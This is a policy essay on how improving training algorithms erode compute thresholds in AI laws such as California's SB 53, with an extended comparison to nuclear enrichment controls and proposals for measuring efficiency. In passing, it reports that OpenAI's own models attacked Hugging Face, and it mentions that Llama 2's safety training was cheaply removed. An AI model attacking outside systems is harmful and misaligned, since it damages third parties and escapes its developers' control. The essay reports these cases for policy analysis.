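The formula treats progress as smooth, but Pilz and colleagues note that algorithmic improvements usually come as separate innovations. A threshold might change little in effectiveness for a year, and then one new method might weaken it as much as several years of typical progress would. The rate can also change. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has sped up, a constant g taken from older data is too low for that company.

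The table also uses a single g for every developer and every scale. Companies keep some of their methods secret, so g may be lower for newcomers than for the leaders. Gundlach and colleagues also found that a decade of progress had helped very small training runs far less than large ones. The estimates become less reliable further down the table.

The formula also assumes that the threshold started at exactly the amount of compute the dangerous capability required. Legislators can leave a margin. If they set the threshold at 10²⁵ for a capability that takes 10²⁶, it works for another 2.1 years at g = 3, or about seven months at g = 60. But nobody derived the actual 10²⁶ threshold from a known danger. In 2023 it was above the training compute of every publicly known model, so the formula can show that a certain level of capability now takes less compute than the threshold, but not that this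 level is dangerous.

### Larger training runs and ordinary models

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which can keep capable models below the threshold, while growing budgets and cheaper chips push other models above it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP reaches 10²⁶ in about 20 months. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would take between six and seven years to make the same increase.

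Their figures for image recognition combine the two processes. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. Two doublings in the price-performance of hardware would explain a factor of 4. That leaves a factor of about 50 for better methods, or 2.7-fold a year, which is close to the historical rate for language models. Only the better methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability.

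In October 2026, David Sacks, an investor known for advising President Trump on AI, objected to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Falling compute prices would give that prediction some support. At an illustrative price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs $10 million. If the price halves every two years, the same training costs $2.5 million four years later, which many start-ups could raise.

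A fixed threshold can include models it shouldn't while missing others it should cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the frontier category as a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could cause unusually serious harm, such as mass casualties. It warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively benign models.

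The main disagreement is over whether a model just above the threshold is benign. Suppose the leading developers were training at 10²⁶ FLOP when the law took effect, and their compute has grown fourfold a year for three years. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP uses one sixty-fourth of the leaders' compute, so it looks ordinary. But if algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year (g = 3), the model is as good as one that would have needed 27 times the threshold under the old methods. That puts it far beyond anything the legislators had in mind, even though it is far behind the leaders' models.

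If 10²⁶ FLOP marked a real danger when the threshold was set, general-purpose models above it should be at least as dangerous now, unless society's defences have improved. Growth in compute alone can't make such a threshold cover harmless models. People who complain that a threshold has become too broad must therefore think that it was always too low, that defences have improved, or that it should rise as leading developers use more compute. Sacks's objection seems to be mainly the last.

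Outsiders can only estimate how many models are above each compute threshold. GPT-4 was probably the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers have since become less open about compute. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025, it called its compute estimates for o3 speculative and could not be certain which base model the earlier o1 had started from. Counts based on such estimates are least reliable near the threshold, where an error of a factor of two can put a model in the wrong legal category.

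### Who reaches a capability first

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of rising efficiency, an access effect and a performance effect. Through the access effect, a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, the same investment produces a better model over time, which helps all developers, including those already in the lead.

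One scenario involves three kinds of developer: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company that does not try to, and an individual or academic group with very little compute. The large company is the first to train a model with some new capability, X. As efficiency improves, the smaller company reaches X, and later the individual or academic group does too. By the time the smaller company has X, however, the large company may have reached a more dangerous capability, Y.

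If the leader has R times as much compute as a follower and both budgets stay constant, the erosion formula implies that the follower reaches X after a delay of ln R / ln g years. For R = 100, the delay is 4.2 years at g = 3 and 1.1 years at g = 60. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, the effective rate at g = 3 is 12, and the delay shrinks to 1.9 years. Heim and Pilz call this delay the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Governments can use it to prepare if the leader tells them what it has found.

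Because of the performance effect, a threshold meant to find new dangers early remains partly useful. It only has to cover the first developers to reach capability X, who tend to use the most compute, rather than everyone who reaches it later. California's legislators seem to have reasoned similarly. According to the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), incident reports will help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge in frontier models. The law's concession about smaller companies allows for the access effect.

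The model is deliberately simple and assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer has the same methods, and that developers use only models they have trained themselves. In practice the leaders have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods private, both of which widen their lead. But a leader who publishes a model's weights gives its capabilities to people who could never have afforded to train it, as Heim and Pilz point out, and no compute threshold delays those people.

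A ceiling on performance would also narrow the lead of developers with the most compute. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute than a student can do almost no better at that task. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, smaller developers will eventually catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders might still run more copies of their models for defence, but they doubt that defence is always possible, because even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

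Some dangerous capabilities may never need much compute. Training AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of the American threshold, and a similar tool could in principle help someone design a weapon. Neither effect matters much for such models, because a general compute threshold would have missed them from the start.

### Claude models below the American threshold

The performance effect helps a law like SB 53 only if the leaders' new models are above its threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. This is a much bigger problem for the law than a small company catching up would be.

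It is also surprising, because fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would put the largest training runs past 10²⁶ FLOP around the middle of 2024 and past 3 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. The trend may still be right for the largest runs, since not every model a company releases comes from one. But the upward drift that Sacks worries about seems to have been slower than the trend suggests, at least for the models that Anthropic chose to release.

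The disclosure is too general to show how quickly efficiency gains are weakening the threshold. "Less than 10²⁶" FLOP could mean 9 × 10²⁵, which would suggest that the threshold is slightly too high, or 10²⁵, which would suggest that it is too high by a factor of ten. Outsiders would need to know which models were below the threshold and by how much, whether the totals include reinforcement learning, as California's definition requires, and whether a larger model supplied any of the training data. "Frontier-advancing" is also a loose term, since a model can lead on one kind of task or at one price without being the best overall.

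Anthropic has an interest in the subject. If Sacks is right about where the draft bill came from, the company already favoured a lower threshold. But a lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the admission is not obviously self-serving. I am inclined to believe the general claim, but I would not calculate anything from it.

SB 53's reporting duty for new frontier models does not apply to the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though Anthropic could publish the same information voluntarily. Anthropic's other duties under the law still apply as long as it has trained at least one model above that threshold.

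An earlier version of SB 53 might have avoided the problem. According to the California Assembly analysis, the authors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, in part by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. Covering those models or keeping that power would have given the state some way to respond to a capable model trained with less compute.

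California may soon change its approach. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the company's own models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports. Nothing in that request singles out the compute threshold as the weakness. In November the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. Its main recommendations, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), are:

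- baseline standards, set by the state, for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting, and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these depends on a particular number of operations. Standards for all AI companies would also cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the state would presumably not want to test every small model as thoroughly as a leading one, so it would need some way to tell them apart. The cap on self-improvement is more directly relevant to erosion, because a model that designs its successors would probably also discover better training methods and so raise g. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports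 that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

### Compute that thresholds miss

A developer can train a capable model below the threshold without a better algorithm, either by using compute that the law does not count or by putting the counted compute to a more productive use than pretraining. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and authors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The total number of operations was then a reasonable guide to capability, but it has become a worse one since.

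Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning, is the clearest case. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while o1, apparently the same model with reasoning training, scored 77 percent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the training, because o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

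DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. Competition problems suit this kind of training because software can check the answers, so other abilities may not have improved as much.

The European and Californian totals both include reinforcement learning but give every operation the same weight. This equal weighting may matter less as reasoning training grows. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal. Reasoning training would then add enough operations to push some models over the threshold, and its growth would have to slow to the pace at which companies can buy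 chips.

When a model is distilled, much of the relevant compute was spent training another model. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a larger one called Behemoth. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a student with 3 × 10²⁵. The student is well below California's threshold, although the pair took 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A regulator who saw only the student might conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, but a newcomer without a teacher could not repeat the result. The teacher was also above the threshold, so the regulator had a chance to examine its capabilities first. Distillation therefore undermines the law's purpose less than a better algorithm would, provided the same law covers the teacher's developer.

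Synthetic data falls in between. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate much of the training text for its model phi-4, which took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. Unlike Biden's order, the EU counts the compute used to generate the text, but it doesn't count the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. Some newer uses are harder to classify. For example, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

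Epoch AI also says that existing rules entirely leave out reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. That is debatable for the EU, whose compute total includes all work meant to improve a model before release. Developers can generate millions of answers to build a reward model, so the amount of compute left out could be large.

A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute on a hard question, searching the web or running code, none of which adds to its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is an ordinary Claude model with tools and software built around it for programming. A regulator who classifies a model before its release can't know what tools people will later attach to it. However, whoever runs the model must supply the extra compute, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts may be practical only on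 large clusters, which governments would find easier to monitor.

Epoch AI argues that regulators could cope by updating their thresholds from time to time if only pretraining algorithms were improving, but that the other changes make this insufficient. That seems right. The highest estimates of g include reasoning training and distilled models, so using one in the erosion formula shows what a developer with access to a teacher model might do, but overstates what a developer could do without one.

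### Whether a threshold fails in the long run

If g stays above 1, T/gᵗ eventually falls below any fixed threshold. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that a ban on training above a set amount of compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain safe. Algorithmic progress breaks the second condition first. Lowering the threshold can restore it, but each reduction extends the rules to smaller clusters, which are more numerous and harder to find. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, no threshold would be practical.

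The formula gives a rough sense of how far away that is. One A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10²² operations in a year at its rated speed. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the compute needed would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to reach that level. That takes 8.4 years at g = 3, 4 years at g = 10 and a little over 2 years at g = 60. These times are probably too short for any given g, because they depend on gains at small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues found much less progress. Any capability must also require some minimum amount of compute, though nobody knows how much.

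Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make researchers forget a method, though they can restore a monitoring system that has lapsed. Barnett therefore concludes that a ban lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well as on computation. The research restrictions would be hard to enforce, and harder still if AI systems could do the research.

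Another reason failure would be lasting is that a trained model is easy to run and copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. If someone trains a dangerous model below the threshold and copies it, lowering the threshold afterward will not affect the copies.

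This is a strong argument against relying on a compute limit to prevent dangerous models indefinitely. It is weaker against laws like SB 53, which require reports rather than prohibiting anything. Barnett says comprehensive monitoring of training may not directly apply to systems based on liability or reporting. A reporting law can miss some models and still be useful, as long as it keeps covering the developers who are first to find new dangers.

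Most published evidence suggests that those developers will still have the most compute. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to scale. Epoch AI criticizes compute metrics but still expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among those who spend the most on compute.

But the data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, well before the models that McCandlish described. Both accounts can be right if Anthropic's smaller models learned from larger ones, since the frontier would then still depend indirectly on big training runs. If the smaller models reached the frontier without learning from larger ones, 10²⁶ FLOP no longer marks it. Publishing the training compute of each model, and of any model it learned from, would do much to settle which explanation is true.

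## Where the comparison with enrichment holds and where it fails

The erosion formula applies to electricity as well as compute. Suppose a treaty signed during the gaseous diffusion era had limited an enrichment company to 100 million kWh a year. At diffusion's 2,500 kWh per SWU, the company could have produced 40,000 SWU a year. With a 1973 centrifuge plant, which used about 350 kWh per SWU, it could have produced about 286,000, and at Urenco's 2025 figure of 33 kWh per SWU, about 3 million. The company could therefore have increased its output 76-fold without breaking the treaty.

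No such treaty existed, but this part of the comparison holds up best. How much of the rest holds depends on how one matches parts of AI training to parts of enrichment.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Electricity, in kWh | Training compute, in FLOP |
| What improves | The process, built into machines | The training method, mostly software |
| Work done | SWU | No agreed unit |
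| Quality of the product | Percentage of uranium-235 | Capability, with no agreed unit |
| Amount of product that matters | The IAEA's significant quantity | One copy of the weights |

One gap in the right-hand column is a counterpart to "4 percent enriched", which would be a number for what the finished model can do. In their compute-uranium appendix, Sastry and colleagues say that numbers can express quality in both fields, and give the level of enrichment and operations per watt as examples. But operations per watt describes a chip rather than a model.

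Training compute also resembles the size of a plant. Belfield illustrates the analogy with a photograph of Amazon's 960-megawatt data-centre campus next to a nuclear power station, and comments that outsiders could detect and monitor both. The campus's power demand is more like that of one of the old American diffusion plants, which averaged about 2,000 megawatts each, than that of all of Urenco, which now runs on about 61 megawatts. Anyone trying to find frontier AI development can still look for very large sites, as intelligence analysts once did for enrichment, but this would get harder if developers learned to do the same work at smaller sites.

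Compute thresholds therefore belong with the process-based controls that centrifuges weakened, such as limits on the number of machines. They have little in common with the 20 percent line for highly enriched uranium, which describes the product.

### The objection that compute is countable

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute, like enrichment, is a physical quantity. Sastry and colleagues include "quantifiability" among the properties that make compute a good place to intervene, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts it as a real parallel between chips and nuclear material. If 10²⁶ operations is as definite as 20 percent uranium-235, perhaps a compute threshold should last as well as the enrichment threshold has.

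A computing operation remains the same unit over time, as does a kilowatt-hour, which utilities have metered for more than a century. Being able to count operations makes a limit on them easier to verify, but it doesn't affect how much people can accomplish within that limit.

The SWU is less like a FLOP than its official definition suggests. Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) calls it the standard measure of the "effort required" to separate isotopes. But a plant's SWU depends on the separation it achieves, so waste does not increase it, whereas a FLOP count includes wasted operations. If one developer reaches some capability with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and another, using an older method, needs 2 × 10²⁶, only the second has trained a frontier model under California's law.

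The objection is stronger when a regulator mainly wants to find the leading developers. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Someone who wants to know how quickly the best models are advancing can concentrate on the largest and most expensive training runs, and counting operations is a fairly direct way to find them. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, is using compute as a proxy that gets worse every year. The comparison with electricity applies mostly to the second case, although it may also apply to the first, since McCandlish states that some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

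### No fixed end point

As enrichment became more efficient, a SWU remained the same amount of work whichever machine did it, and a weapon still required the same amount of material. An official who learned that efficiency had risen tenfold could therefore tell that the same power supply now did ten times as much work towards producing that material.

The comparison fails mainly because AI regulators have no such end point. Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which ranks models, is the nearest thing to a common unit, but no score on it marks where danger begins. Barnett thinks benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to infer a level of risk from their results and even harder to draw red lines. Because nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, Barnett thinks governments may recognise a dangerous point only after passing it.

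Toner imagines a world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first governments could track large stocks of uranium and advanced facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop like that, but Toner thinks AI is doing so, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

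Whether enrichment offers a precedent depends on whether compute is compared to uranium or to electricity. Most proposals to control chips compare it to uranium. On that comparison, nuclear history has no precedent for the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, because better enrichment never reduced the uranium-235 that a weapon needed. There is a precedent if compute is compared to electricity, since better enrichment did reduce the electricity needed. But nuclear officials also controlled the material, and those controls remained useful after controls on the process had weakened. A law that uses compute alone to decide which models it covers has no second set of controls.

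The point at which a capability becomes dangerous depends on defences, so even a good scale of capability would not be enough to identify it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Defenders adopted the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing, so an ability that could have been alarming became part of ordinary security work.

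One can add defences to the erosion formula. Suppose that, with training methods held constant, better defences would raise the compute needed for a seriously harmful model by a factor of d each year. A threshold that starts at T should then be at

T × (d/g)ᵗ

after t years. If g is 3 and d is 2, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should fall to 4.4 × 10²⁵ in two years, compared with 1.1 × 10²⁵ if defences stand still. If d is also 3, the threshold need not move at all. Nobody has measured d, which surely differs between hacking and biology. It could even be less than 1, for example if someone found a way to turn models already in circulation into much better hackers. A precise estimate of g would leave all of that uncertain.

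There may also be no clear line between safe and dangerous AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in their AI Frontiers commentary that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Klyman and Piliero add that no particular capability separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They describe the nuclear line as a hard one, but this is truer of the material than of the equipment, because the same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons material. Inspectors therefore have to measure the output.

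### Decades against months

Between 1973 and 2025, the electricity that centrifuges used per SWU fell from about 350 kWh to 33 kWh, or a little over 4 percent a year. That is a g of about 1.05 in the erosion formula, and a tenfold improvement took half a century. At the historical rate for language models, a g of 3, a tenfold improvement takes 2.1 years, and the entire 76-fold improvement from diffusion to Urenco's present machines would take about four years.

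Efficiency improvements can take effect faster in AI than in enrichment, partly because an enrichment company has to build new equipment to use them. The Georges Besse II plant took more than five years to go from its first commercial production to full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI developers can use a better algorithm in their very next pretraining run.

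Algorithmic efficiency improves faster than enrichment efficiency did, which makes measurement more urgent for AI than it ever was for enrichment and makes nuclear history a poor guide to how quickly officials should respond. The Nuclear Suppliers Group went more than thirteen years without meeting, and its equipment list was still usable, though badly out of date. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year (g = 3) for thirteen years, an unchanged compute threshold would be 1.6 million times too high.

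How steadily efficiency improves matters as well as how fast. Enrichment had one large change of process, which cut electricity use about sevenfold at 1973 figures, followed by slow refinement. AI progress may have been similarly uneven, since Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they could reconstruct to just two changes. If AI instead improves through many small steps, as people often assume, a trend line should be more reliable than it would have been for enrichment, and regular measurement more useful. A regulator can't extrapolate to the next invention on the scale of the transformer, and would do better to measure again soon after one appears. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that a single breakthrough in cheap training could destabilise a policy that relied mainly on keeping AI from spreading.

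### Copying methods and models

Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs, but Pakistan still had to obtain the parts, which gave exporters another chance to stop the programme. They mostly missed it. A training method needs no special parts, so anyone who reads the paper or hires someone who knows the method can use it on chips they already own. This strengthens the case for tracking algorithms, because exporters have no list of components to control instead. Tracking would be uneven, though, because a regulator can read published methods as easily as a competitor can but may not hear of secret ones.

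A training method is of little use without enough chips, which narrows the contrast with enrichment. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research which found that information about weapon design was often not enough for a country to build a nuclear weapon. Knowing how to train a frontier model is likewise often not enough to train one, but a better method also reduces the number of chips needed.

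The comparison fails for trained models because they can be copied. Someone who wants twice as much enriched uranium has to enrich twice as much. When Libya gave up its centrifuges, it no longer had them. Governments do not know where Iran's highly enriched uranium is, but whoever holds it cannot copy it.

Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and whoever receives them can use the model without any training compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to this. They also cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip, which suggests that safety training offers little protection once others have the weights. A government also could not easily prove that it had destroyed a model. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips and saves more along the way,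 and he considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Copying therefore limits what a regulator can achieve by tracking efficiency. An estimate of g helps predict who could train a dangerous model, but not who could download one.

Uranium is also easier to inspect because it is radioactive, and many safeguards methods depend on matching its emissions to its composition. A model's weights reveal its size but not how long it trained, so a regulator who wants to know the training compute has to rely on records.

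### Who gains from better methods

Centrifuges helped small enrichment programmes most, because they made small plants affordable. In AI, the measured gains have instead favoured the developers with the most compute. If that continues, the most alarming part of the nuclear precedent, that much poorer programmes could afford to enrich uranium, would be a weaker guide to AI than the simple erosion formula implies.

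The historical pattern may not continue, particularly under a limit on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability equals compute, T, multiplied by the quality of algorithms, A, but only while A is smaller than T. If developers stopped adding compute, better algorithms would eventually stop helping, and capability would level off at T². The paper then suggests another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their runs kept getting larger. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

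Estimates of g from years of rapid growth in compute could then be wrong if the law restrains that growth. Reporting laws like California's probably have little effect on what researchers study, but a strict cap on compute could redirect a good deal of research towards getting around it. Ho and colleagues leave open how far efficiency gains depend on scale, because testing this would require estimating progress at fixed compute budgets of very different sizes.

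### Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy

Most published criticism of the analogy targets proposals to control AI the way governments control nuclear material. Horowitz and Kahn make this criticism most directly in their AI Frontiers commentary. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Enriched uranium and plutonium fit that description, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips fit it much less well, because smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own.

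This is a serious problem for an AI non-proliferation treaty but not for the narrower argument about thresholds. Horowitz and Kahn list more efficient algorithms among the reasons controlling chips will not be enough. Even if they are right about uranium, a government that uses a compute threshold still needs to know how fast more efficient algorithms are loosening it.

Another objection is that AI chips have many more legitimate uses than uranium. Uranium in bulk has few uses besides weapons and electricity, and a government can monitor it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. To learn what people are doing with chips, a government would have to look into the affairs of many businesses and individuals. This hardly matters at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which affects a few rich companies. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent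 of high-end chips produced in 2022, and they want small-scale computing left alone. But the objection gets stronger each time a regulator lowers the threshold to follow algorithmic progress, and eventually the rules will reach people who have good reason to object.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan claim that the nuclear non-proliferation regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. This is true of the measures of material but less true of the export lists, which suppliers have had to revise several times since 1974. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably say that a regime for AI needs far more frequent repairs, and the figures for g support this.

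The analogy's defenders claim less for it than their critics sometimes suggest. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear regime developed over decades, largely in response to crises, that border officials can't detect chips the way they detect radioactive material, and that enriched uranium implies a narrower set of uses than a capable model does. They are encouraged that governments have managed to control a dangerous and useful technology at all. Belfield argues that governments can put off deciding on an international agreement because the export controls they are likely to strengthen anyway will keep the option open.

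Hatz describes a more specific defence by Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verify nuclear arms control. Baker argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as the nuclear checks that have succeeded, if governments prepare early and focus on things like chips. That may well be true, but an inspector could verify every operation in a training run and still not know whether the total was too low to matter.

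### No rate and no target

The comparison still supports updating the thresholds. A limit on an input to a process allows more output as the process improves, and enrichment shows this happening with a physical, well-measured input. Readers who find the erosion formula too abstract might reasonably find the history more convincing. But it is only one history, and as Hatz's review notes, scholars who draw on the nuclear past cannot compare it with a second run of events.

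The enrichment precedent does not supply a rate either. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that the American defense secretary Robert McNamara expected as many as eight more countries to have nuclear weapons by 1973, with many others able to follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Someone tracking efficiency would have made roughly the same kind of forecast. By 1973 China had nuclear weapons and, by most accounts, so did Israel, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. The forecast was poor, but the prospect of many new nuclear states helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Estimates of falling cost were useful as a reason to act, even though they could not show how many countries would build a bomb.

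Nuclear officials could keep the 20 percent line as a fixed target while enrichment machines changed. AI regulators would have to decide which capability worries them and work out how much compute it currently takes before they could use an estimate of g to calculate how far to move a threshold.

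## How a regulator could track efficiency and adjust a threshold

To find out how much compute a capability takes today, a regulator needs the training compute of many models and their scores on a test that stays comparable from year to year. Somebody then has to turn these data into an estimate and publish it with a realistic range, and developers and legislators have to believe it.

### Compute reports, tests and a publisher

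The regulator would want separate compute figures for each model's pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and for any teacher model, because a single total can make distillation look like a better algorithm. Developers would also need common rules about what goes under each heading. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write such rules for a proposed limit on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Rules for training totals need much the same qualities they wanted: simple enough for experts to agree on, hard for companies to escape by relabelling their work, and more likely to count too much than too little.

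The tests are harder to keep comparable, because models eventually score near the maximum. An index that links many tests reduces this problem, but its scores are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives each model on its capabilities index an upper and a lower bound. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about as wide as the 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's best released model and its strongest internal one in November 2026, which Anthropic measured on its own version of the index. The two versions may not share exactly the same scale, but a regulator who relied on such an index could have trouble distinguishing a model's score from its successor's.

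Epoch AI and METR already publish estimates of this kind. They can't compel companies to report anything, but a government body could. Union Carbide's centrifuge study for the US Atomic Energy Commission is a loose nuclear precedent. The Iran agreement set a procedure for measuring centrifuges, but nobody has yet agreed on a similar one for AI models.

Outsiders can measure some progress without help from the companies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, combining one year's recipe with another year's data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is a ten-millionth of California's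 threshold, some gains grow with scale, and the most valuable methods may never appear in a public recipe. The result is therefore more useful as a rough lower bound than as an estimate for the leading companies.

### Trade secrets

Companies rarely describe their best training methods, because rivals would copy them. A model's compute total doesn't reveal those methods, but a rival who knows it can combine it with the model's public test scores to work out how efficient they are. From that, the rival could learn that a large improvement exists and whose staff to hire to get it.

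OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this drawback when he published some of the company's internal measurements in November 2026. He wrote that the measurements give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). When METR wrote a report on Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, for similar reasons.

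A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish only figures for the whole industry. But there are so few leading developers that an average would hide little. If three companies report and the regulator publishes the mean, any two of them can combine their numbers to calculate the third's. Publishing counts in wide bands, such as the number of new models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, would reveal less. The regulator's files would also attract spies, which is a reason to collect only totals and leave the methods with the companies.

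The other option is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic commits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to hosting evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor measures including how the company allocates its compute. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' disclosures. The public can't see all the information available to embedded evaluators, so it has to take their conclusions largely on trust.

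### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki's disclosure concerned pretraining loss. To calculate it, a developer gives a model a passage of text and records the probability the model assigned to each piece that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability). A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is the exponential of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

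OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample was small.

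Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has some advantages. It summarises broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate the way test scores do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A better pretraining algorithm also loosens a compute limit but not a loss limit, because it achieves lower loss with the same compute.

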